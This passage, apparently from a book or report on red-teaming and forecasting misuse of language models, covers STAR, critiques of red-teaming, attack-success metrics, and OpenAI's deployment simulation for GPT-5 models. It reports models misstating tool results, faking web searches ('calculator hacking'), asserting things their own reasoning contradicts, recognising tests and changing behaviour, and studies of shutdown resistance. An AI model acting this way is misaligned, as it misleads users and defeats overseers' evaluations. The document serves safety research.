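For hate speech, members of the group said the model had broken the rule in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The size of the overall gap is unclear because the paper gives the outsiders' combined rate as 30% in one place and 39% in another. In the written explanations, which are more useful, members of a group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders were more inclined to excuse replies that included disclaimers.

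When two judges differed widely, a third read their reasons and gave another opinion, and the researchers kept all three opinions. Some disputes arose because the rules were unclear, for example about whether a story with a prejudiced character counts as promoting prejudice. A majority vote would have hidden such questions, which a company can settle in its rules.

The random combinations also showed that the model was more likely to repeat stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Separate tests of race and gender would have missed this, because neither made a clear difference alone. STAR tested the model only in English, and the researchers couldn't recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they wanted. They also doubted that people could keep more than about five instructions in mind.

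The writing-assistant team could adapt the method by randomly choosing the type of business, the language, the stated purpose and the tone of the review. Some combinations would produce hostile reviews that name an employee. Such a review could get a waiter fired. The team should ask restaurant workers how serious this harm is, since marketers are less likely to think of the waiter.

### The charge of security theatre

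Feffer and colleagues object more broadly that "red-teaming" covers so many activities that an outsider can learn little from the word about what a company has done. They examined 104 research papers and six exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. The exercises differed in what they tested, who took part, how long participants had and what was published. The US executive order on AI then in force mentioned red-teaming eight times without specifying who should do it or which risks it should cover. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting the practice as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a display that reassures regulators and the public without making them much safer.

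All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, which suggests that red-teaming is more than a performance. But none led to a decision against release, and only half of the companies and organisers published specific examples of what they had found. A company may reasonably fix a fault and go ahead with the release, but outsiders often couldn't tell whether it had fixed the fault. Feffer and colleagues worked from public documents, so companies may have done more than they disclosed, though the lack of disclosure is part of the complaint.

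Red-teaming can also focus on the wrong part of a product. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that the practice has dealt too narrowly with technical flaws in models. Testing only the writing assistant's model would miss the account limits and payment checks, which may be the best defence against an agency that needs thousands of reviews. Microsoft instead attacks complete products as a real adversary might. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on this experience, though it accepts that some scepticism about red-teaming is healthy.

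STAR addresses part of the criticism, because outsiders can see which combinations the testers tried and repeat them. Feffer and colleagues also suspect that a company's own testers will rarely recommend blocking a release, and that outside testers who do usually can't enforce the recommendation. Petri's move to Meridian Labs partly helps with this, because an independent organisation can maintain the tests and publish embarrassing scores, but the company still decides what to do about them.

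### Why a success rate is not a forecast

Most red-teaming papers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. This rate depends on the evaluator, which is one reason a rate of 5% doesn't mean a 5% chance that something will go wrong after release.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. The researchers then had eight automated evaluators judge the same replies from two open-weight models, and one researcher labelled 1,040 of the replies by hand. The evaluators all agreed on 928 of these but disagreed on the other 112, which included most of the replies that the researcher had labelled harmful. The table shows how two of the evaluators reversed the comparison between the models.

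| Judge | Success rate against Llama 2 | Success rate against Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 harmful replies from Llama 3, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews. The writing-assistant team could have run this classifier and wrongly concluded that its product was very safe. OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged many replies in which Llama 3 had refused to discuss bombs, apparently because the refusals mentioned bombs. The human labels came from one person and are also imperfect. Wan and colleagues advise researchers to state what they count as harm, check the evaluator against a small hand-labelled sample, and use more than one evaluator when comparing models.

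Testers' attempts are not a sample of what users do. This is a bigger problem than errors in judging, and even a perfect judge would not solve it. Weidinger and colleagues took conversations from three red-teaming exercises, and real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly, and sorted them by theme. The table gives the share of each collection that fell under each of some of these themes.

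| Theme | Anthropic, 2022 | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Images and software | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | None | 13.5% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias, mainly about women | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Online accounts and passwords | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

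STAR instructed its testers to write about bias, so its figure for that theme is unsurprising. But almost a third of the real complaints concerned advice and recommendations, which hardly any red-teamers had tried. The real complaints are also incomplete. For example, an agency that gets the forty reviews it asked for has no reason to flag the conversation, and the shoppers who later read those reviews never see the conversation.

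Automated audits have the same limitation. Anthropic explains that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on how many of the seeds could bring out the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. If the team added fifty seeds about fake reviews, the assistant's average score for cooperating with misuse might get worse even though the assistant hadn't changed.

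To forecast misuse from a success rate, the team would also have to know how often people will attempt it. Suppose the assistant complies with 40% of requests for fake reviews. If one conversation in 100,000 contains such a request, a million conversations will produce about four successes. If one in 1,000 does, they will produce about 400. The red-teaming results don't show which request rate is more likely.

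A low rate can also mislead, since real attackers don't stop after one attempt. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of working, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The damage depends on how many reviews that person gets from one success and whether the shopping site catches them. The team could reasonably fix the fault without waiting for a forecast, because the agency owner's request worked and a real agency could make it too. To estimate how many such requests to expect, the team would need conversations with people who weren't paid to attack the assistant.

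## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

A company that already runs a chatbot has millions of real conversations with users. Deployment simulation, a method OpenAI published in June 2026, replays them with an unreleased model, so nobody has to invent users. Because the messages are a fair sample of ordinary use, the company can also use the share of replies with a given fault to forecast how common that fault will be after release.

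### Five steps from old conversations to a forecast

Suppose the writing assistant has been on sale for a year and its maker wants to give it a new model. If the team followed *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, it would take five steps:

1. Sample past conversations. A program picks user messages at random from recent traffic. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discards the rest.
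2. Generate new replies. The new model answers the last message in each opening, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Look for new faults. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Freeze the graders and count. The team adds any new fault to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each fault, and measures how often each one occurs. If a grader flags 30 replies in 100,000, the forecast is 30 per 100,000.
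5. Check the forecast. After release, the same graders label the model's replies to real users. The team can then see whether it overlooked a kind of fault, whether it correctly predicted which faults would become more common, and how close its rates were.

A café owner's opening might contain three requests and the old assistant's answers to the first two. The new model answers only the third request, and the simulation stops there. The researchers simulated several further turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

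The team freezes the graders because changing them after release could make a poor forecast look good. But the forecast still predicts only what the graders will flag. If they miss half of the fake reviews both before and after release, the forecast may match the measured rate while the true rate is twice as high.

The last step resembles Chan's 2024 proposal, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, to ask developers to predict the results of tests they had not yet run. A developer whose predictions were little better than chance would probably not understand how its test results carried over to new situations. Chan's proposal would check the predictions against further tests, whereas deployment simulation checks them against real use. Chan also wanted to know whether developers could predict better than people who knew only basic facts about a model. OpenAI's researchers used an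 even simpler baseline, the assumption that nothing would change.

### Forecasts for the GPT-5 series

The study's 1.3 million conversations came from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

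They compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used in launch decisions. These are real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. A rise in failures from one model to the next might still indicate that failures would also rise in real use.

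For comparable categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in only seven (54%). With only 13 cases, these percentages are sensitive to a few results. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test gave no direction. Without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks to nine out of ten against seven out of ten.

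It did not do better overall than assuming that each fault would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The researchers scored a forecast *p* against *K* flagged replies among *N* real ones with the loss

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

A lower loss is better, and a forecaster minimizes expected loss by stating the true rate. Errors in forecasting common faults usually affect the loss more than errors in forecasting rare ones. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for six of the categories.

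| Fault | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as fact what its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

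The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools three times as often, which anyone who assumed no change would have missed. But it wrongly predicted that the model would state fewer falsehoods that contradicted its own reasoning, when the rate actually rose.

The forecast for calculator hacking, the last fault in the table, had the largest error. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall, but it tripled, leaving the forecast 21 times too low. An assumption of no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Without this category, the two methods would have scored almost the same.

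The simulation was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. OpenAI rightly argues that large changes are the most important to predict. But a developer learns which rates have changed a lot only after release, so it can't tell beforehand whether to trust the simulation or the old rate.

The forecasts might improve if the team used the simulation only to estimate the change between models. The team could simulate both models, divide the new model's simulated rate by the old model's, and multiply the old model's real rate by the result. A bias that affected both models equally would cancel out. On the published figures, this method would have raised the forecast for hate from 25 to 31, against a real rate of 39, and the forecast for harassment from 37 to 54, against 63. It would have made the forecast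 for sexual content worse, so it needs testing on later releases.

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.4 without seeing the real rates, though they did some of the work after the model's release. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They revised them on 20 April, after improving the simulation, and first looked at the real rates the next day. Later they corrected two mistakes, including an error in an old rate that had favoured the simulation. The simulation did not clearly beat the old rates in any of the three versions. Nine of the 13 cases behind the 92% come from earlier models, for which the researchers made the forecasts in retrospect.

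Across all the forecasts, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15. This is precise enough to tell a common fault from a rare one, but a team could easily mistake a small increase for an improvement.

Press coverage can make the results seem stronger. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% and 54% figures but omits the comparison with unchanged rates and the 21-fold error.

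### Separating errors in the setting from changes in traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't work like the real product, or because people send different messages after the release. To separate these causes, the researchers also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. If the simulation matched the real product perfectly, this should reproduce the real rate, apart from random variation.

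Let *A* be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers messages sent to GPT-5.2, *B* the rate when it answers messages sent to GPT-5.4 in the simulation, and *C* its real rate. Then

*A* / *C* = (*A* / *B*) × (*B* / *C*).

The ratio *A* / *B* shows the effect of different traffic, because the model and the setting stay the same. The ratio *B* / *C* shows the effect of the simulated setting. The two effects can cancel, so a forecast will be right by luck if the change in traffic halves it and the setting doubles it.

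The setting caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error in calculator hacking. With a perfect setting, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, and they have since fixed this.

The result is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict people. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out only a few months apart and served similar purposes, so a large change in traffic was unlikely. A model with a new capability might attract very different requests.

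The rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week while a single model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period, and concluded that the latest ones might have given better forecasts.

### Finding a fault nobody had listed

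Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the automated audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had been using the method then. Because the new model writes new replies, a replay can reveal a fault that doesn't appear in the original conversations and that no one thought to test for.

This was the only important new fault the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, and it was fairly common. They acknowledge that one success gives limited evidence about what else the audit would catch.

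They also audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, found no new kind of misbehaviour, and concluded that none occurred more often than about three times in 100,000. A kind of misbehaviour that occurred at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. But the conclusion depends on the audit detecting every new kind that appears at least ten times, and the calculator case is weak evidence that it does.

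### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already influenced the results of some tests of models' behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the awareness and decreased when they added it.

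Apollo Research, where Hobbhahn works, ran into this problem when it tested Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card, part of which is reproduced in a forum thread by Ivanov, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. But Apollo didn't think the results provided much evidence, because the model's output so often mentioned being in a test.

Replayed conversations contain fewer clues that the model is being tested, because real people wrote the messages. OpenAI's researchers measured the difference with GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they had a separate copy of the model classify each conversation as a test or not. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the traditional tests as tests, depending on the type. It also labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests. It often mislabelled real conversations because a user was trying out the model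 or wanted help with a school assignment.

They then searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the traditional alignment tests, but in 0.018% of real conversations. They also looked for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how overseers will judge the model. It appeared in 62% to 76% of samples from the alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the results for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

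The 98.9% is a little less alarming than it looks because it shows that a copy of the model could recognise the tests when shown the whole conversation and asked directly, not that the model recognised them while working. Some tests were obvious, such as problems from a mathematics competition. OpenAI adds that many of its own traditional evaluations use real traffic and don't have this problem. The searches of the model's reasoning are better evidence of whether it recognised the tests while working, though they would miss any suspicion it didn't write down.

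Models can suspect a test in real conversations too. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply explained that models sometimes mention a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since they last read it. This happens both in the simulation and in real use. Removing all such mishaps to avoid suspicion would therefore make the simulation less realistic.

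### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat requires little more than its text, but a coding agent reads files, runs commands and sends requests to other computers, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Those files and services may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, such as leaking confidential data.

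The researchers therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4, replacing the final turn with one by GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 tried to open a file, GPT-5.4 generated what the file might have contained.

With no further help, the invented responses were easy to spot. A judge model compared the real ending of a session with the simulated one and mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator four aids:

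- the original session, so that it could return the same result for the same command
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run some commands for real
- a searchable collection of past commands and their results
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not change anything

Each of the four aids helped on its own. With all four, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

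The judge was also a version of GPT-5.4, and a better judge might notice more. But the researchers had improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, which makes the result more convincing than if the judge had stayed the same. They also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with the same model and found rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. This shows that the setting was realistic for a model whose actions resembled those in the original sessions. The original session is a less useful guide when a new agent acts very differently, which is when a developer most needs the simulation.

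### Privacy and outside auditors

The messages in a replay come from people who were trying to get something done. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allowed it to use their data to improve its models. Before the evaluation, software removed identifying information, and the published results contain only totals and statistical comparisons.

These precautions can't protect everyone equally. A nurse who asks a chatbot to translate a patient's symptoms may have agreed to let the conversation be used, but the patient probably hasn't. Even with the name removed, a neighbour may recognise the patient's story.

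The choice of conversations affects the forecast too. The researchers left out conversations from business accounts and from people who had refused permission, as well as temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The resulting forecast provides little information about how the model would behave for a hospital with a business account or someone who uploads a letter for translation. People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive. If misbehaviour is more common in those conversations, the forecast will be too low for the product as a whole.

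Outsiders can't check a forecast against private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, whose contributors received free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and explicitly agreed to the publication of their anonymised chats. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, where chance would give 50%. So an outside auditor could use these public conversations to get a rough idea of which faults are common, but would often be wrong about which model is safer. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that replaying WildChat conversations also exposed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, although the conversations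 are much older than the fault.

Auditors are also at a disadvantage because companies don't publish their models' full reasoning, which a grader may need to tell a lie from an honest mistake. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the graders, the average error for dishonesty and similar faults rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

These results may overstate how useful WildChat would be to auditors of other companies, because both WildChat and the real traffic came from ChatGPT, and another company's chatbot may attract different people. WildChat is also a poor substitute for the work of coding agents, since it contains ordinary chats. The researchers recommend that other developers publish how well WildChat predicts their own models' behaviour.

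### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Some failures would be serious even if they happened only once in ten million conversations. Suppose a failure has that probability, *p*, in every conversation, and a team replays *n* = 1,000,000 of them. The chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ ≈ 9.5%.

The team would most likely not see the failure. It would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

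A clean result does set an upper limit. The team can look for the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With a million conversations, the limit is about three in a million, or 30 times the true rate in this example. If the product handled a billion conversations, the true rate would produce about 100 failures, but the team's test would not rule out 3,000.

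Even that limit assumes a perfect grader. If the grader detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles to six in a million. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would also produce about 100 false alarms in a million conversations, and someone would have to read every flagged reply to find out whether any was a real failure.

Stratified sampling uses the available conversations more efficiently. The team divides them into groups, or strata, takes more from the groups where it expects failures, and then corrects for having done so. If group *i* makes up a share *W*ᵢ of all traffic and has a failure rate *r*ᵢ in the sample, the overall estimate is

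*W*₁*r*₁ + *W*₂*r*₂ + …

Suppose 1% of the writing assistant's conversations mention customer reviews. An ordinary sample of 100,000 would include about 1,000 of them. The team could instead take 50,000 conversations that mention reviews and 50,000 that don't. If it found ten batches of fake reviews in the first group and none in the second, the estimated rate across all conversations would be 0.01 × 10/50,000, or two in a million. An ordinary sample of the same size would probably contain none.

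Finding no cases in the other 50,000 conversations rules out only rates above about 60 in a million. Cases could still occur in conversations like these, since an agency might ask for "customer voices" without using the word "review". The team has measured the risk much more precisely where it expected to find it than elsewhere.

OpenAI's researchers mention stratified sampling as a future improvement. The company has since announced LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most valuable data for a safety evaluation. Such a tool could help choose the groups to sample from.

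A similar correction works for a model's replies to a single message. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, changed a model's internal signals to make harmful replies more likely. They then weighted each reply to undo the change. If the altered model was 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counted as one hundredth of a failure. For *k* replies *x*ᵢ, the estimate is

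(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ),

where *h* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and altered models would write it. This technique is called importance sampling.

Angell and colleagues' method matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. They also showed how misleading a single reply can be. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, gave its most probable answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. When they made each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it complied at least once with 74%. Rewording a request, even without intent to trick the model, could change the probability of compliance by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for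 one request may be of little use for predicting the response to another that means the same thing.

### Extrapolating from small samples

Jones and colleagues try to forecast the most dangerous query among a large number without having seen it. They convert each test query's probability *p* of drawing a harmful reply into a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. If *S* is the share of queries that score above *ψ*, the line is

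ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*.

To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for *ψ*.

Suppose such a line shows that −ln *p* halves with every tenfold increase in queries, where *p* is the worst query's chance of drawing a harmful reply. Halving −ln *p* means taking the square root of *p*, so if the worst of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance, the worst of 10,000 would have a chance of about 3%, and the worst of 100,000 about 18%. Even if the developer saw only harmless replies in the test, it should expect at least one query after release to draw harmful replies fairly often.

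The 86% success rate in forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000 was one of the better results. Across all combinations of models and sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this method's were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The method also worked fairly well for questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown under different instructions.

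Jones and colleagues had a language model write the dangerous queries. For most forecasts, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than generating and judging thousands of full replies. Real users' messages are more varied than these generated queries, and the difference turned out to matter.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applies the method to WildChat messages marked as toxic and forecasts the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

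They explain this partly by the fact that a small sample can miss an entire kind of message. If one message in 10,000 uses a trick that works well on the model, a test with 250 messages will probably contain none. The line then fits the other messages accurately but does not account for the trick. The highest scores may also curve upwards, so a straight line falls below them even if the sample includes every kind of message.

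No forecaster can recover information that the sample doesn't contain, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. They train it so that the scores in a small sample predict the highest scores in a larger one, while discouraging changes that make it riskier. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. A gentler form of training on toxic messages, which changed the model very little, cut it by a factor of about three. The experiments used small models and simple failures, and it isn't yet clear whether the training would work for a large commercial chatbot.

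### Old messages and new users

Deployment simulation forecasts how a new model would reply to people who were using an old one. It can't show how people will respond to the new model, even with larger samples and better statistics. If an old writing assistant produced stiff, repetitive reviews, dishonest agencies would have had little reason to use it, and few of their requests would appear in the past traffic. A new model that could write reviews in forty convincing voices might attract them within weeks.

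The old model's replies also shaped the past conversations. If it refused to write fake reviews, the agency owner probably gave up, so the replay includes the first request but not the twenty that might have followed if the assistant had agreed. The simulation tests one reply to each opening and doesn't show what the user would have done next. A simulated user could continue the conversation, but the forecast would then depend on how closely that user resembled a real one.

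*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* states that its results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. This limits the method's value for the releases that cause most concern. It works best when a familiar product gets a somewhat better model, as happened several times with the GPT-5 series. A company with no earlier product, or one adding a camera to a text translator, has far fewer relevant conversations to replay.

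The conversations also don't show what happens to other people. A grader can count fake reviews, but it can't determine how many shoppers believed them or whether a restaurant closed. The team still needs the former moderator and the restaurant owner to help it understand those consequences.

A developer can reduce some of the uncertainty by releasing a model to a few people first, though early users may not resemble later ones. Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to forecast after release, using each day's messages to update the estimate of how soon a serious failure is likely. Some people will already be using the model by then, but the developer may still be able to act before someone sends the worst query.

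## What was foreseen and what happened in writing, translation and search

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019. At the start it published the uses it hoped for and the misuses it feared, so readers can compare them with what people did. Most makers of translation and search tools have left no such list, so readers have to infer their expectations from their warnings, tests and apologies.

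### GPT-2 and the fakes nobody found

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The company expected such models to lead to writing assistants, better chatbots, translation and speech recognition. It also imagined people using them to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive and fake content, and produce spam and phishing messages. It said there could be other malicious uses it couldn't yet anticipate.

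With further training on Amazon reviews, GPT-2 could already write fake reviews for a given star rating and product category. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model and released a smaller one with 117 million parameters. In May 2019 it released a version about three times as large and gave bigger ones to partners who studied security and AI.

Before the final release that November, researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72, and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small gain between the last two as a reason to release the full model. Other partners, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught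 about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

These tests covered what the model could write and whether readers would believe it, but they couldn't show whether spammers would want to use the model. After nine months, OpenAI had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The most likely explanation is that GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be worth misusing. It usually took a few tries to get a good sample, and even on familiar topics only about half the samples were reasonable. A misuse scenario would have had to explain why a spammer would use GPT-2 instead of reusing an old message. But OpenAI could also have missed some misuse, because people who download a model can run it without the developer knowing. The company admitted that it couldn't be aware of every threat. Delaying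 the release may also have reduced misuse, though nobody can tell how much from a single release.

### What customers did with GPT-3

OpenAI could see much more of how people used GPT-3, which it offered from June 2020 through an API, a service that lets outside developers send text to a model running on the company's computers. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code. The hundreds of people and groups it stopped from misusing GPT-3 had a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

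OpenAI distinguishes misuse it hadn't anticipated from misuse it had anticipated but expected to be less common. Medical spam seems to belong to the second group, since spam was on the 2019 list. Racist role-play is harder to find on that list, which mostly concerned text aimed at other people. Someone acting out a fantasy may want the text for private use.

OpenAI also expected propagandists to use GPT-3 for long misleading articles, like those people had written by hand in earlier influence operations, so it limited the length of the model's output. A pilot study of longer texts, run before the company had built much more on this assumption, showed that the limits had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, might be the greater danger.

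Existing benchmarks helped less, because some measured only one narrow kind of bias and others used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike anything a customer would write. To anticipate the medical spam, the team could have asked which tasks GPT-3 would make cheaper for people who already made money from deception.

### Fraud and propaganda by 2026

Language models have since become much better at writing, and both scammers and propagandists use them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, that advertised to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist passed the men on to human scammers, who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages demanding larger and larger payments. The agency was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, though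 this estimate is based on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT.

Another group posed as lawyers who could recover money that people had already lost to fraud. It used ChatGPT to make fake documents, including a bar association membership card, but most often to translate messages to and from its victims. This closely resembles the fraud scenario for the tourist app, and a developer who looked only for fake documents would have missed the group's main use of ChatGPT.

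Influence operations have also turned out differently from what people feared in 2019. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to Russian and Iranian operators. NPR (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russians seemed to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. They had also set up a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published seems to have been original work by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for.

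In 2019, the fear was that models would make fake content cheap to produce, and they have. But getting people to read it is still difficult. OpenAI's February report describes a single batch of AI-generated posts, some of which received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more than the text. In the October cases, stories placed in established news outlets seem to have reached more people than fake social media accounts did. A Russia-linked campaign that OpenAI exposed in August had its own website and an index of national "sovereignty", but appears to have reached relatively small audiences. A misuse scenario that included a step for how the text reaches readers would have drawn attention to this difficulty.

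All of this evidence comes from the company whose product the operators misused, and it covers only those who got caught. Careful operators may run a model on their own computers instead. One case from February shows how little a developer may see. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. A red team testing the model's behaviour would have been right to count the refusal as a success, but it did not protect the prime minister.

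### How professional writers use chatbots

The writing assistants that OpenAI expected in 2019 are now ordinary tools. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (Ivanova, Fedorova and Artemova, 2025) reports a survey of 301 writers from 49 countries, 73% of whom used AI chatbots. Of those who did, 56% used them almost always and 35% often.

Thirty-six of the writers also used a chatbot to draft an advertisement for a local event in a language other than English, then revised it. Most had given chatbots poor ratings in those languages or had commented in detail on the chatbots' behaviour. Even so, 58% made only minor edits, while 25% rewrote the draft heavily. The measure of editing compares strings of characters, so correcting the date of the event would barely affect it. Still, a developer can't assume that a professional will catch a chatbot's mistakes by rewriting everything.

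Some writers had gone beyond the official uses to interpret Old Hebrew, look for emotional support in their native languages and help older relatives with translations. The relatives, like the patient in the hospital, depend on a system that someone else operates.

Ivanova and colleagues also found that nearly half of the multilingual writers used chatbots only in English, and 60% of these had never tried another language. Some avoided languages that they wrongly believed the chatbots didn't support. Replaying past conversations wouldn't reveal this, so a developer would have to ask the writers.

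The sample probably overstates how common heavy use is. All the writers worked through Toloka, a platform where people write text for training AI systems, and only about 40% of those invited completed the survey.

### Translation in police stops

Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, according to company figures reported by Colliander (2026) in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*. Google has long advised users that the service isn't "intended to replace human translators". The company seems to have foreseen that some people would rely on the service too much, though its advice doesn't indicate which people.

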